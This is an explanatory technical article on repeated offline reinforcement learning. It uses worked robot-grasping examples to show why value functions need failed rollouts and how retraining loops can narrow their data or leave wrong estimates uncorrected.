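# Repeated offline reinforcement learning: why agents need failure data, and how retraining loops narrow or confirm their own errors

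## What is repeated offline learning, and how can it go wrong?

Repeated offline reinforcement learning is a way of improving a robot or software agent in rounds. In each round, the agent makes a batch of attempts at its task without being updated. Engineers then train a new version on the recordings and use it to collect the next batch. The method suits machines that cannot cheaply or safely learn while they work. However, because the agent produces much of its own training data, a weakness in one version affects the data from which the next version learns.

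### Basic terms

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a cup. At every moment the arm is in some *state* (here, what the camera shows and where the joints are) and takes an *action*, a small movement of the arm or gripper. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. Textbooks write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one recorded attempt from start to finish. The *reward* is a number attached to each step, such as 1 at the step when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, so a successful attempt has a return of 1 and a failed one 0. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for each step of delay.

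A *value function*, or critic, is a learned estimate of expected return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, gives the two standard versions. V(s) is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state s. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

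Suppose the gripper hovers over the cup and can close on the handle, which works 80% of the time, or on the rim, which works 40% of the time. The current policy does each half the time. Then V is 0.6, Q is 0.8 for the handle and 0.4 for the rim, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2.

Suppose an engineer has a large store of this robot's rollouts and wants to train a new policy. *Behaviour cloning* trains a network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, whether they succeeded or failed, so it reproduces the even split and the 60% success rate. *Filtered cloning* does the same with only the successful rollouts. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as giving successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0. Two thirds of the successes used the handle, so the filtered clone uses it two thirds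 of the time and succeeds about 67% of the time. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses the stored data to estimate how good the actions are and favours the better ones, with no new interaction during training. If its estimates are right, it can choose the handle every time and reach 80%.

The stored data came from a *behaviour policy*, which may be an earlier network, a person at the controls or a mixture. Learning from this data is difficult mainly because the new policy is supposed to act differently. Levine and colleagues describe the problem as answering "what if" questions, because the training method has to evaluate courses of action that the recordings may barely show.

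A policy cloned from perfect recordings can still make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues restate an older theorem about a cloned policy that is given the correct action for every recorded state and errs with probability ε on similar states. Over a task of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can move the arm into positions that no recording covers, where it keeps making mistakes. If the training data instead come from the states that the learned policy itself reaches, again labelled with correct actions, the bound grows only with Hε. For a 100-step task and an error rate of 1%, those terms are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake. A robot practising alone has nobody to label the correct actions, so the theorem does not carry over directly, but it does give a reason to collect more data, since a new batch covers the states that the current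 policy reaches.

### The loop in four steps

One round of the loop goes as follows.

1. Collect: run the frozen policy on the task and record a batch of rollouts.
2. Label: mark each rollout with its outcome, by hand or with an automatic check. The labels determine the rewards.
3. Fit the value function to the stored rollouts.
4. Fit a new policy, using the value function to tell better actions from worse ones. This step is called *policy extraction*. Freeze the result and return to step 1.

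*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which describes the robot system RECAP, sets out the same sequence, with labelling as part of collection. The batches collected each round are small by machine-learning standards. Dong and colleagues ran 10 to 20 rounds of 200 rollouts each on simulated tasks. *OVOGO* (2026), which also trains robot policies, adds 100 rollouts per round for each of ten simulated tasks.

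Papers differ in how they handle data from earlier rounds. Dong and colleagues pool every batch since the first. *OVOGO* keeps the original human demonstrations available in every round. *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an advertising system that trains each new policy on the latest batch alone, so whatever the latest policy did not do is missing from the next policy's training data.

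The loop falls between two better-known methods. In fully online learning, the policy changes while it collects data, sometimes after every step. One-off offline learning trains a policy on an existing dataset and collects no more data. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed placing algorithms on this scale by counting the distinct policies that collected their data. If an algorithm deploys I policies and each gathers B steps of experience, it uses I × B steps in total, but its "deployment efficiency" depends on I alone. SAC, a standard online algorithm, used half a million to a million deployments on common simulated benchmarks, while one-off offline learning uses one. Matsushima and colleagues trained simulated walking and running bodies from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments.

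Repeated offline learning therefore differs from online learning by degree, and its names reflect this. Levine and colleagues trace the term *growing-batch* learning to a 2012 chapter by Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller, who contrast growing batches with "pure" ones that never change. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) classify most modern algorithms that reuse old experience as growing-batch, including ones that most people would call online. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a chain in which each controller is trained on its predecessor's logs, and calls this *batched* reinforcement learning. Matsushima and colleagues introduced the term *deployment-efficient* learning, and mention *semi-batch* as an older term for much the same thing.

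Since then, Li and colleagues have used the term *iterative offline* reinforcement learning, Amin and colleagues *iterated offline* reinforcement learning, and Dong and colleagues *batch online* reinforcement learning. At Siemens, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) used *iterative batch* reinforcement learning in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*. Plain "batch reinforcement learning" is best avoided because some authors use it to mean learning from a fixed dataset and others use it to mean the loop. Levine and colleagues pointed out this confusion in 2020, and a thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), still warns about it.

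### Why practitioners work in rounds

The usual reason is that a half-trained policy can do damage. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment and driving as examples, and Najib and colleagues are concerned with industrial control. Matsushima and colleagues add that safety methods often give no guarantee in practice once neural networks are involved. Somebody therefore has to check each new policy before it runs, which is feasible for ten policies but not for a million.

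Long episodes can force the same choice. In the auto-bidding system of Li and colleagues, which places advertisers' bids in online auctions, one episode is a day's campaign. Many bidding agents can run side by side for a day and fill a large dataset, but an algorithm that needed thousands of consecutive updates would take years. Li and colleagues also worry that frequent updates would make bidding unstable. For robots, the motive is often more mundane. Dong and colleagues want to separate training from deployment so that the robot need not train while doing its job.

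Working in rounds has drawbacks. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) observes that data collected in a few large batches is much lower in quality and diversity than data from continual interaction. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) criticises an earlier iterative offline system as slow, and proposes that a fleet of robots instead move from offline training to online learning in the field.

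### Bootstrapping, extrapolation error and pessimism

Most steps of the cup task earn no reward, so a value function needs some other way to judge them. *Bootstrapping* trains one estimate on another:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. When the gripper moves towards the cup, r is 0, so the training target for that movement is the network's current estimate for the position it leads to. Updates like this pass the value of a success back to earlier movements, one step at a time, but they also pass back errors in the estimates. Amin and colleagues instead fit V directly to the returns that the rollouts earned. They describe this as less optimal than learning a Q-function from old data, but simple and highly reliable.

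Bootstrapping becomes dangerous when a′ is an action that the data hardly contain. Suppose no rollout shows the gripper shoving the cup sideways. The network still outputs a number for shoving, and nothing in training holds that number near the truth. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy *extrapolation error*:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}_{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$$

This error is the true value minus the value computed from the stored batch 𝓑. A method that looks for the action with the highest estimate will tend to find overestimated ones, even if the estimates are not too high on average. Bootstrapping then copies the inflated values into the estimates for earlier states.

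Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents at the same time, with the same algorithm and on the same stream of experience from a simulated hopping robot. The only difference was that the first agent chose the actions and the second just learned from the recordings. The second agent did markedly worse in every trial. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found a related pattern in a simulated maze with a method meant to serve many tasks from one dataset. As the datasets became smaller and poorer, the method predicted higher values, although all the resulting policies earned low returns.

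Nothing corrects such an error in a single round, but in a loop the next round may. If the new policy shoves the cup, the cup falls over, and the following batch contains the evidence. Acting on an overestimate thus produces exactly the data needed to lower it, which Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call *corrective feedback*. However, getting this data means a round of knocked-over cups, and many practitioners chose offline learning to avoid such failures.

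They therefore add *pessimism*, also called conservatism, which marks down whatever the data cover poorly. In simplified form:

$$Q_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \alpha\, u(s,a)$$

The term u measures uncertainty, and α sets how heavily it counts. A common variant penalises the new policy for departing from the behaviour policy. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why lowering uncertain scores helps. When a decision-maker picks the option with the highest score, one badly overestimated option is enough to cause a bad choice. Underestimates do less harm, since a good result requires only that one good option keeps a fair score. Pessimism accepts more underestimates in exchange for fewer overestimates. It can also go too far, and Buckman and colleagues show that with a heavy enough penalty for departing from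 the recorded behaviour, the method simply imitates that behaviour.

### Narrowing and self-confirmation

The loop can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. In *distribution narrowing*, the collected data covers a smaller range of states and actions with each round. In *self-confirmation*, a wrong estimate persists because the agent, acting on it, never collects data that could contradict it.

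Narrowing can happen even when every estimate is correct. In the original example, the handle really is the better grasp. As the robot learns this, it uses the handle more in each round, until new batches contain almost no rim grasps. This becomes a problem only when circumstances change. If the robot is given a cup without a handle, it has little recent experience to draw on.

To illustrate self-confirmation, suppose instead that the rim grasp works nine times in ten, but the first batch contains only two attempts at it, both on wet cups, and both slipped. The value function rates the rim grasp near zero, so the new policy avoids it. Later batches may vary widely in cups, tables, lighting and angles of approach, but none contains a rim grasp on a dry cup. The estimate therefore stays wrong, even though a general measure of variety in the data could stay high throughout.

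The expression is also used in a related sense in work on language models. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies models that earn reward for agreeing with their own most confident answers, so confidence in a mistake raises the reward for it. The reward itself is wrong in that case, whereas in the cup example every outcome label is true and the error is in an estimate that is never tested against further outcomes.

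The estimate in that example is too low, which is the typical error. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses what psychologists call the hot stove effect. A learner keeps trying options that look good, which corrects overestimates, but it avoids options that look bad, so underestimates persist. The bias arises even if the learner only tries bad-looking options less often. In Denrell's example, an option has a true average payoff of zero. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is 1/6, close to the truth. After a first average of −1, it is −2/3. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but a loop with only a few rounds may end before that happens.

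Errors can persist even when no data are missing. Kumar and colleagues gave a bootstrapped learner every possible transition in small artificial tasks, weighting each by how often the current policy would visit it. In one case, the value error fell quickly, then settled well above zero. Heavily weighted states had inherited errors from states with little weight, so more training on the inherited errors did not remove them. This is not strictly self-confirmation, because the dataset contained the contradicting evidence, but it shows that broad coverage alone cannot guarantee correct values.

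Denrell's asymmetry also changes the case for pessimism when training is repeated. Buckman and colleagues are right to treat overestimates as the greater danger for a single batch. Over many rounds, however, an overestimate is usually discovered when the policy acts on it, while an underestimate can go unnoticed. Pessimism produces more underestimates, so a setting of α that protects the first deployment may keep good actions out of every later batch.

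## Why does a value function need failed attempts as well as successes?

A value function can separate good actions from bad ones only if the recorded outcomes differ. Suppose an engineer tidies up the cup robot's data by deleting every failed rollout. With no discount for delay, every remaining rollout has a return of 1 from every state along it. The best-fitting value function outputs 1 everywhere, and so does the best-fitting Q-function:

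$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

If the data contains only successes, no recorded action looks better than any other, so a method that favours high-advantage actions ends up copying the data. The same would happen with a web agent whose stored tasks had all succeeded. Failures alone are just as uninformative, since every value is then 0.

Successes do carry some information in their frequencies, which is how filtered cloning beat plain cloning in the earlier example. But the number of successes depends on how often the robot tried an action as well as on how well the action works:

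$$P(a \mid \text{success}, s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\; P(\text{success} \mid s, a)$$

If the robot tries a poor grasp often enough, most of its successes will come from that grasp. Correcting for this requires knowing how many times the robot tried each grasp, and deleting the failed rollouts makes that count incomplete.

Many systems also reward speed. Returns then vary among the successes, so the value function looks more informative, but it can favour the wrong action. Suppose a fast grasp takes 5 seconds and succeeds in 10 of 20 tries, while a careful grasp takes 8 seconds and succeeds in 18 of 20. On the successes alone, the fast grasp costs 5 seconds and the careful one 8, so the new policy should hurry. Now keep the failures and count each one as a cost of 60 seconds:

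$$\text{fast: } 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 60 = 32.5 \qquad \text{careful: } 0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 60 = 13.2$$

The careful grasp now ranks above the fast one. The engineer has to choose the failure penalty of 60, but the careful grasp wins at any penalty above 11.75 seconds. Even if a fumble does no harm and the robot just tries again, the careful grasp is quicker on average. At 8 seconds per attempt it takes 8.9 seconds per lifted cup, while the fast grasp, at 5 seconds per attempt, takes 10.

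Further rounds do not correct the mistake if the engineer keeps deleting failures before training. The new policy uses the fast grasp every time and half its attempts fail, but the value function is never trained on the failures that would correct it.

### What failed rollouts add

Failures show where safe behaviour ends. If a mobile robot has driven through the middle of a doorway a hundred times, its data contain almost nothing about how close it can get to the frame. A few scrapes against the frame would show where that limit is. Such data matter more in "critical" states, which Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) define in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* as states where only a few actions lead to a good result. A narrow doorway is critical, and so is the moment when a gripper closes on an object. In the middle of a wide corridor, or while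 the arm is still far from the object, many different actions work.

Failed rollouts can also contain useful parts. Suppose ten rollouts carry a cup quickly to the edge of a shelf and then drop it, while ten others reach the same position by a slow detour and place the cup successfully. If the value function averages the returns of whole rollouts, the quick carry gets a value of 0. Bootstrapping instead gives it the value of the position it leads to, which is above 0 because the slower rollouts succeed from there. The new policy can therefore combine the quick carry with the successful placement, which researchers call *stitching*. Filtered cloning cannot do this because it discards the failed rollouts, including their quick carries. Levine and colleagues imagine stitching across tasks, where a robot that has cooked onions with meat, and carrots with cucumbers, might learn to make onion and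 carrot soup without any new practice.

Finally, failures reduce overestimates. A network trained only on targets of 1 has not learned to output a much lower value for a cup sliding off the table. Training on a stored failure corrects some of this extrapolation error before the next round, but only for similar mistakes.

### Which step was to blame?

It is hard to tell from a failed rollout which of its actions were bad. A robot arm may make 95 sensible movements, fumble the next and then move aimlessly until time runs out, but every step gets the same outcome label. *PICA* (2026), which trains a monitor to predict when a robot policy needs help, labels every step of a timed-out rollout 1 and every step of a successful rollout 0. It calls this a "weak outcome label". It also divides each rollout's contribution by its length so that long attempts don't dominate the training.

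What makes such crude labels usable is comparison across many rollouts. Take the 40 grasps from the example, with the simple 0 or 1 reward, and suppose that all of them begin with the same approach to the cup. Overall, 28 succeed, so V is 0.7 throughout the approach. Choosing the fast grasp lowers the expected return to 0.5, and if the cup then slips it falls to 0. The failed rollout has therefore lost 0.7 in total:

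$$\underbrace{0}_{\text{approach}} \;+\; \underbrace{(0.5 - 0.7)}_{\text{choosing the fast grasp}} \;+\; \underbrace{(0 - 0.5)}_{\text{the slip}} = -0.7$$

The value function doesn't penalize the approach, because equally good approaches also led to successes. Without those successes, V would have been 0 from the start and could not have dropped at the slip, so the slip would have looked harmless.

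Learned values can behave in roughly this way on real robots. *Learning While Deploying* plots them for two attempts at making Gongfu tea. In the successful attempt, the value rose as the robot neared the end of the task. In the failed one, it fluctuated but stayed lower after the robot stopped making progress. These episodes were hand-picked, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

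Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compare how many rollouts a learner needs to sort out this blame when it gets a reward at each of H steps and when it gets a single number per rollout. In their standard case, that number is an unbiased but possibly noisy measure of the total reward. To get within ε of the best policy, the learner then needs on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts, even with good coverage. The corresponding bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². For a 100-step task, the extra factor of H means about 100 times as many rollouts, leaving constants aside. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this. Their hard case is a simple chain of steps with two actions and no uncertainty about which state comes next, so the extra rollouts are needed entirely because H rewards are combined into one label.

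Things get much worse if the label is 1 only when every stage succeeds and nothing else reveals how a stage went. Then the learner may need on the order of 2^H rollouts. A combination lock gives the intuition. Suppose it has H switches, each with two positions, and opens only if all of them are right. Random attempts set each switch correctly half the time, so the data cover every correct setting well. But only one attempt in 2^H opens the lock, and a failed attempt does not show which switches were wrong. Ren and Xie show that, with n rollouts, the expected shortfall from the best policy in the worst case is at least

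$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{\,1-H}\right)$$

Getting this bound below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 rollouts for 20 stages and more than 268 million for 30. This is the same identification problem as before, because nearly every rollout has the same label.

Most robot tasks are easier than the lock. The camera usually shows whether a stage worked, such as whether the cup is in the gripper, and the loop normally starts from a policy that already succeeds some of the time. An assembly task is closer to the lock if a loose screw shows up only at the final test. Ren and Xie also identify conditions under which the number of rollouts needed grows only polynomially with H. Roughly, differences between stages must show clearly enough in the final outcome, and must not fade when bootstrapping passes values backwards. If a task violates the first condition, adding more failures does not help,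 but labelling each stage does.

### Can pessimism do without failures?

The argument so far seems to call for data on bad behaviour of every kind. There is a serious theoretical case against that. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage relative to the best policy alone. Let d*(s,a) be how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there, and μ(s,a) how often that pair appears in the data. The single-policy coverage number C* is the smallest number for which

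$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{*} \quad \text{for every state and action}$$

If the choice is between grasps and the best grasp makes up half the data, C* is 2. If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1. The definition does not require any examples of bad actions.

A few isolated bad actions in the data can still cause the overestimates that pessimism guards against. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' example, the best action always gives a reward of 1/2 and makes up most of the dataset. The other actions give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of them appears only once and happens to give 1, it has the highest average, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average will choose it. For any dataset of at least 500 samples, there are problems in which this rule gets nearly 0.3 less reward on average than the best action, even though that action makes up more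 than 90% of the data.

Their remedy is a specific form of pessimism, the *lower confidence bound*, whose penalty shrinks as the count N(a) grows:

$$\hat{r}(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions and δ sets how cautious the bound is. With ten actions and δ = 0.05, an action that averages 0.5 over 900 tries scores about 0.44, while the lucky action with its single reward of 1 scores about −0.73. For a one-step choice like this, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N), ignoring logarithms, where N is the size of the dataset. When the agent must choose in several situations and the data are nearly expert, the loss shrinks as fast as 1/N.

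An even simpler rule can work if the best action makes up more than half the data in a one-step problem. The learner can ignore the rewards and pick the most common action, and its chance of error falls exponentially with N. This is pure cloning, which needs good data but doesn't need to know which attempts failed or succeeded. It breaks down completely once the best action makes up less than half the data. An engineer seldom knows which case applies to a dataset, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases for this one-step problem.

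So near-expert data can be enough, and a robot need not try every bad action. But it still isn't safe to delete failures, because the theory assumes that the recorded rewards for an action are a fair sample. If the engineer deletes the failed grasps, both types of grasp have an average reward of 1, and only the penalty distinguishes them. The rule then picks the careful grasp, because it has 18 recorded successes and the fast grasp has 10. If the robot had tried the fast grasp 60 times, it would have had about 30 successes with it, and the rule would have picked the fast grasp instead.

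Pessimistic learning sometimes works even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On several datasets from a simulated hopping robot, the learned policies beat both the policy that collected the data and a policy trained to imitate it, and some even beat policies trained on the true rewards.

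A small grid world shows how this can happen. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped when an attempt touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic method favors paths along which the data continue, and the longest of these lead to the key, so the method finds them whatever the reward labels are. Li and colleagues call this preference for staying within the data a "survival instinct", and they call data "positively biased" when the paths it favors are also good ones. They conclude that offline reinforcement learning can succeed if either the rewards are right or the data have this bias.

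They found the same effect in some tasks where a simulated arm has to reach a goal. For each of 15 tasks, they recorded 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 by a noisy version of it, stopping unsuccessful attempts after 500 steps. When trained with wrong rewards, the two most strictly pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat cloning. The effect can also improve safety. When Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from a benchmark and ran ordinary offline learning on the rest, the agents performed about as well as those trained with specialised safe-learning methods, though safety violations remained high in one group of tasks.

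The data in the hopping and lava examples still include failures. A fall or a touch of lava ends the recording, and this early ending marks the failure as a label would, so the examples don't show that failure data are unnecessary. The effect is weaker where failures leave no such mark. In one benchmark, a simulated running robot whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour policy or its clone. Results were also worse on diverse datasets from several policies, because there were many ways to stay within the data and only some of them were good. A loop that pools batches from successive policies builds this kind of dataset.

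Deleting failed grasps also causes a problem that this sort of caution cannot solve. The fast grasp remains in the data because half of its attempts worked, but every recorded fast grasp now ends with the cup held firmly. In the remaining data, it never leads to an unfamiliar state, so a preference for familiar states does not penalize it.

### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

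Kumar and colleagues use the same coverage number, C*, to examine when offline reinforcement learning is better than cloning. If the data come exactly from an optimal policy, no offline method can improve on cloning by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. But this condition is easily broken. Human demonstrators make small errors, and if the robot starts from different positions in use than in training, C* exceeds 1 even when every recorded action was right. Offline reinforcement learning can then do better, particularly when only a few states are critical. In the other states, it can use the rewards to find any good-enough action, whereas cloning is trained to match the demonstrator in every state.

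The case is stronger for noisy data. The bound for cloning contains a term (C* − 1)H/2, which more data does not shrink, because cloning copies bad actions along with good ones. Filtering out poor rollouts reduces C*, but it also leaves less data. Kumar and colleagues show that pessimistic offline learning from noisy data can achieve an error that grows with √H, whereas the error of cloning the same amount of *expert* data grows with H. If the task becomes four times longer, the first bound doubles and the second quadruples. This result requires the data to include, with some minimum frequency, all the states and actions that the best policy visits more than rarely. Failures help meet this condition if they widen coverage around the good path, but failures far from that path do not help, however many there are.

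To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic offline algorithm, to train policies for simulated manipulation tasks. They trained some policies on expert data and others on the same amount of data from a noisy expert, including failed attempts.

| Simulated task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
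| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The last two columns use the same algorithm on different data, so comparing them shows the effect of the data. The gains are very large, but the failures alone don't account for them, because a noisy expert also succeeds in more varied ways. CQL also needed careful tuning. Without it, CQL trained on the expert data reached only 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% on the three tasks, below cloning on two and slightly above it on the other. The tuning used no extra rollouts, so it would at least be possible on a real robot.

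Kumar and colleagues also suggest an easy way to get noisy data, which is to train a policy to imitate the expert, run it, and store what happens, as in the first round of the retraining loop.

### Mixed data on robots

Newer robot experiments also support using mixed data, but they isolate the effect of failures less clearly. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) trained policies to insert chips and take apart blocks, using 10, 50 or 120 hours of demonstrations, corrections, clumsy actions and failures. Plain cloning improved little beyond 50 hours, while training that used a value function to emphasise the better actions kept improving. This shows that copying all actions equally makes poor use of mixed data, but a filter that kept only the successes might have achieved some of the same gain.

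A 2026 student project from a Stanford course has the same gap. The students applied the RECAP method to an openly released policy for a humanoid robot, on a simulated task of bending down and picking up an object. They collected 500 rollouts, of which 320 (64%) failed. They trained a value function to predict the time to completion, counting every failure as the worst possible time. They then labeled the 30% of steps with the highest advantages "high" and the rest "low", and trained the policy with this label in its instructions. The policy succeeded in 30.8% of 500 test episodes when given the "high" label and 21.5% when given the "low" label. Cloning the same 500 rollouts without labels gave 18.2%.

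The labels clearly helped on this task, but the course report has no control that clones only the 180 successes, so it cannot show that the failures added anything beyond marking what to leave out. There is some reason to doubt that they added much. The students computed an advantage as the actual return minus the predicted one, and gave every step of a failed rollout the lowest possible return, so even a good step in a failed rollout could not score above zero. The experiment also covered only one task with one training run, and the improved policy still did worse than the policy that collected the data, which succeeded 36.0% of the time.

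Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) include the missing control in a navigation study, *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal without a map, using 200,000 stored samples from successful and collision rollouts in a ratio of 9 to 1. They trained the value function on both kinds of rollout but let the policy imitate only the successes. They also reduced collision samples to 1.5% of each batch for the value function, because they worried that a larger share would make the robot too cautious. The table gives rates averaged over three simulated rooms and the collision rate in the hardest one.

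| Training method | Success | Collision | Collision, hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function on both, policy on successes | 85.3% | 10.9% | 25.3% |
| Offline learning on successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Offline learning on both, simply mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 32.4% |

The methods rank in the order the argument predicts, but the differences are small. The separated method's collision rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of offline learning on successes alone, and the reported spreads for those two averages were 1.6 and 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on a real wheeled robot and a four-legged one. In the trials shown, only the separated method avoided both colliding and getting stuck, but they give no success rates.

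The poor result for simple mixing is perhaps more useful. That method weighted actions by their estimated advantage, but every recorded action kept some weight, so the policy still partly imitated the robot driving into things. Excluding collision rollouts from the policy's training data prevents this, but also discards the sensible driving before each crash. Whether excluding them is better depends on how well the value function can distinguish that sensible driving from the actions that led to the crash.

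## How is a policy drawn from mixed data, and how fast does each method narrow it?

A stored failure can teach the value function something and still harm the new policy, if the policy imitates it. What happens depends on the policy extraction method. Retraining loops mostly use one of four: filtered cloning, advantage-weighted regression, advantage conditioning, or sampling several actions and taking the best. In idealised form, they all multiply the old probability of an action by a factor f that is larger for better actions:

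$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, f(s,a)$$

Here π_ref, the reference policy, is the behaviour policy that produced the stored data, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The methods differ in f, which determines how fast they narrow the data. None of them can bring back an action whose probability under π_ref is zero.

### Filtered cloning

Filtered cloning adjusts the policy to maximise

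$$\sum_{(s,a)} w \,\log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad w = 1 \text{ after a success, } 0 \text{ after a failure}$$

Failed rollouts drop out, while every step of a successful one counts in full, including any fumble from which the robot recovered. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no discount, the earlier formula for how often each action appears among the successes becomes:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

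Brun and Sun (2026) analyse the effect of repeating this update in a loop in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. In the original cup example, the handle succeeds 80% of the time and the rim 40%, and each is used half the time. One update raises the handle's share to two-thirds, as found earlier.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) used a typical setup, with 20 rounds of 20 rollouts. Each round retrained the policy on the expert demonstrations plus all successful rollouts so far. The success rate rose at first, then improved little.

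### Implicit Q-learning

The other three methods need estimates of how good the actions are. Dong and colleagues get them from implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. It estimates the value of the better recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones. This avoids the extrapolation errors that can enter bootstrapping when the training target uses the highest Q over all possible next actions. Using the recorded next action in the target would also avoid those errors, but it would only measure how good the old behaviour was on average.

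It does this with a lopsided squared error, called the expectile loss:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\;u^2\Big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, so V settles at the average. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives τ = 0.7 as the typical setting. At that setting, an error is weighted 0.7 when V is too low for the recorded action and 0.3 when V is too high, so V settles higher. For the two grasps, minimising this loss gives V = 0.4 + 0.4τ, which is 0.60 at τ = 0.5, 0.68 at τ = 0.7 and 0.76 at τ = 0.9. V approaches the handle's 0.80 as τ approaches 1.

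An ordinary squared error then trains Q on the result:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Kostrikov and colleagues use two separate losses so that lucky outcomes do not inflate an action's value. Applying the expectile loss directly to outcomes with τ = 0.9 would give the rim grasp a value of 0.86, because its occasional successes would count nine times as much as its failures. Instead, an ordinary squared error averages over luck, and the expectile loss compares actions. The separation is imperfect because, with a high τ, V follows the largest Q estimates, including those of actions that were tried only a few times and got lucky.

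Neither loss depends on the policy, so an engineer can fit the value function once and then try several ways of extracting a policy from it.

### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, imitate every recorded action but give better ones more weight:

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A large β makes the weights nearly equal, so the method approaches plain cloning. A small β concentrates the weight on the best actions. (Kostrikov and colleagues and Dong and colleagues write exp(βA), so their β works the other way round.)

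The exponential follows from a trade-off. Suppose the new policy should choose actions with high advantages but pays a price β for departing from π_ref. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical. In each state, the problem is then to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

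At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. This requires A(s,a) − β log(π/π_ref) to be the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

An engineer can't write this policy directly into a neural network, but can approximate it by training the network to imitate the stored actions, each weighted by exp(A/β). The stored actions are samples from π_ref, and the weighting lets them stand in for samples from π*. With advantages of +0.2 and −0.2, the handle's share becomes 60% at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 0.1.

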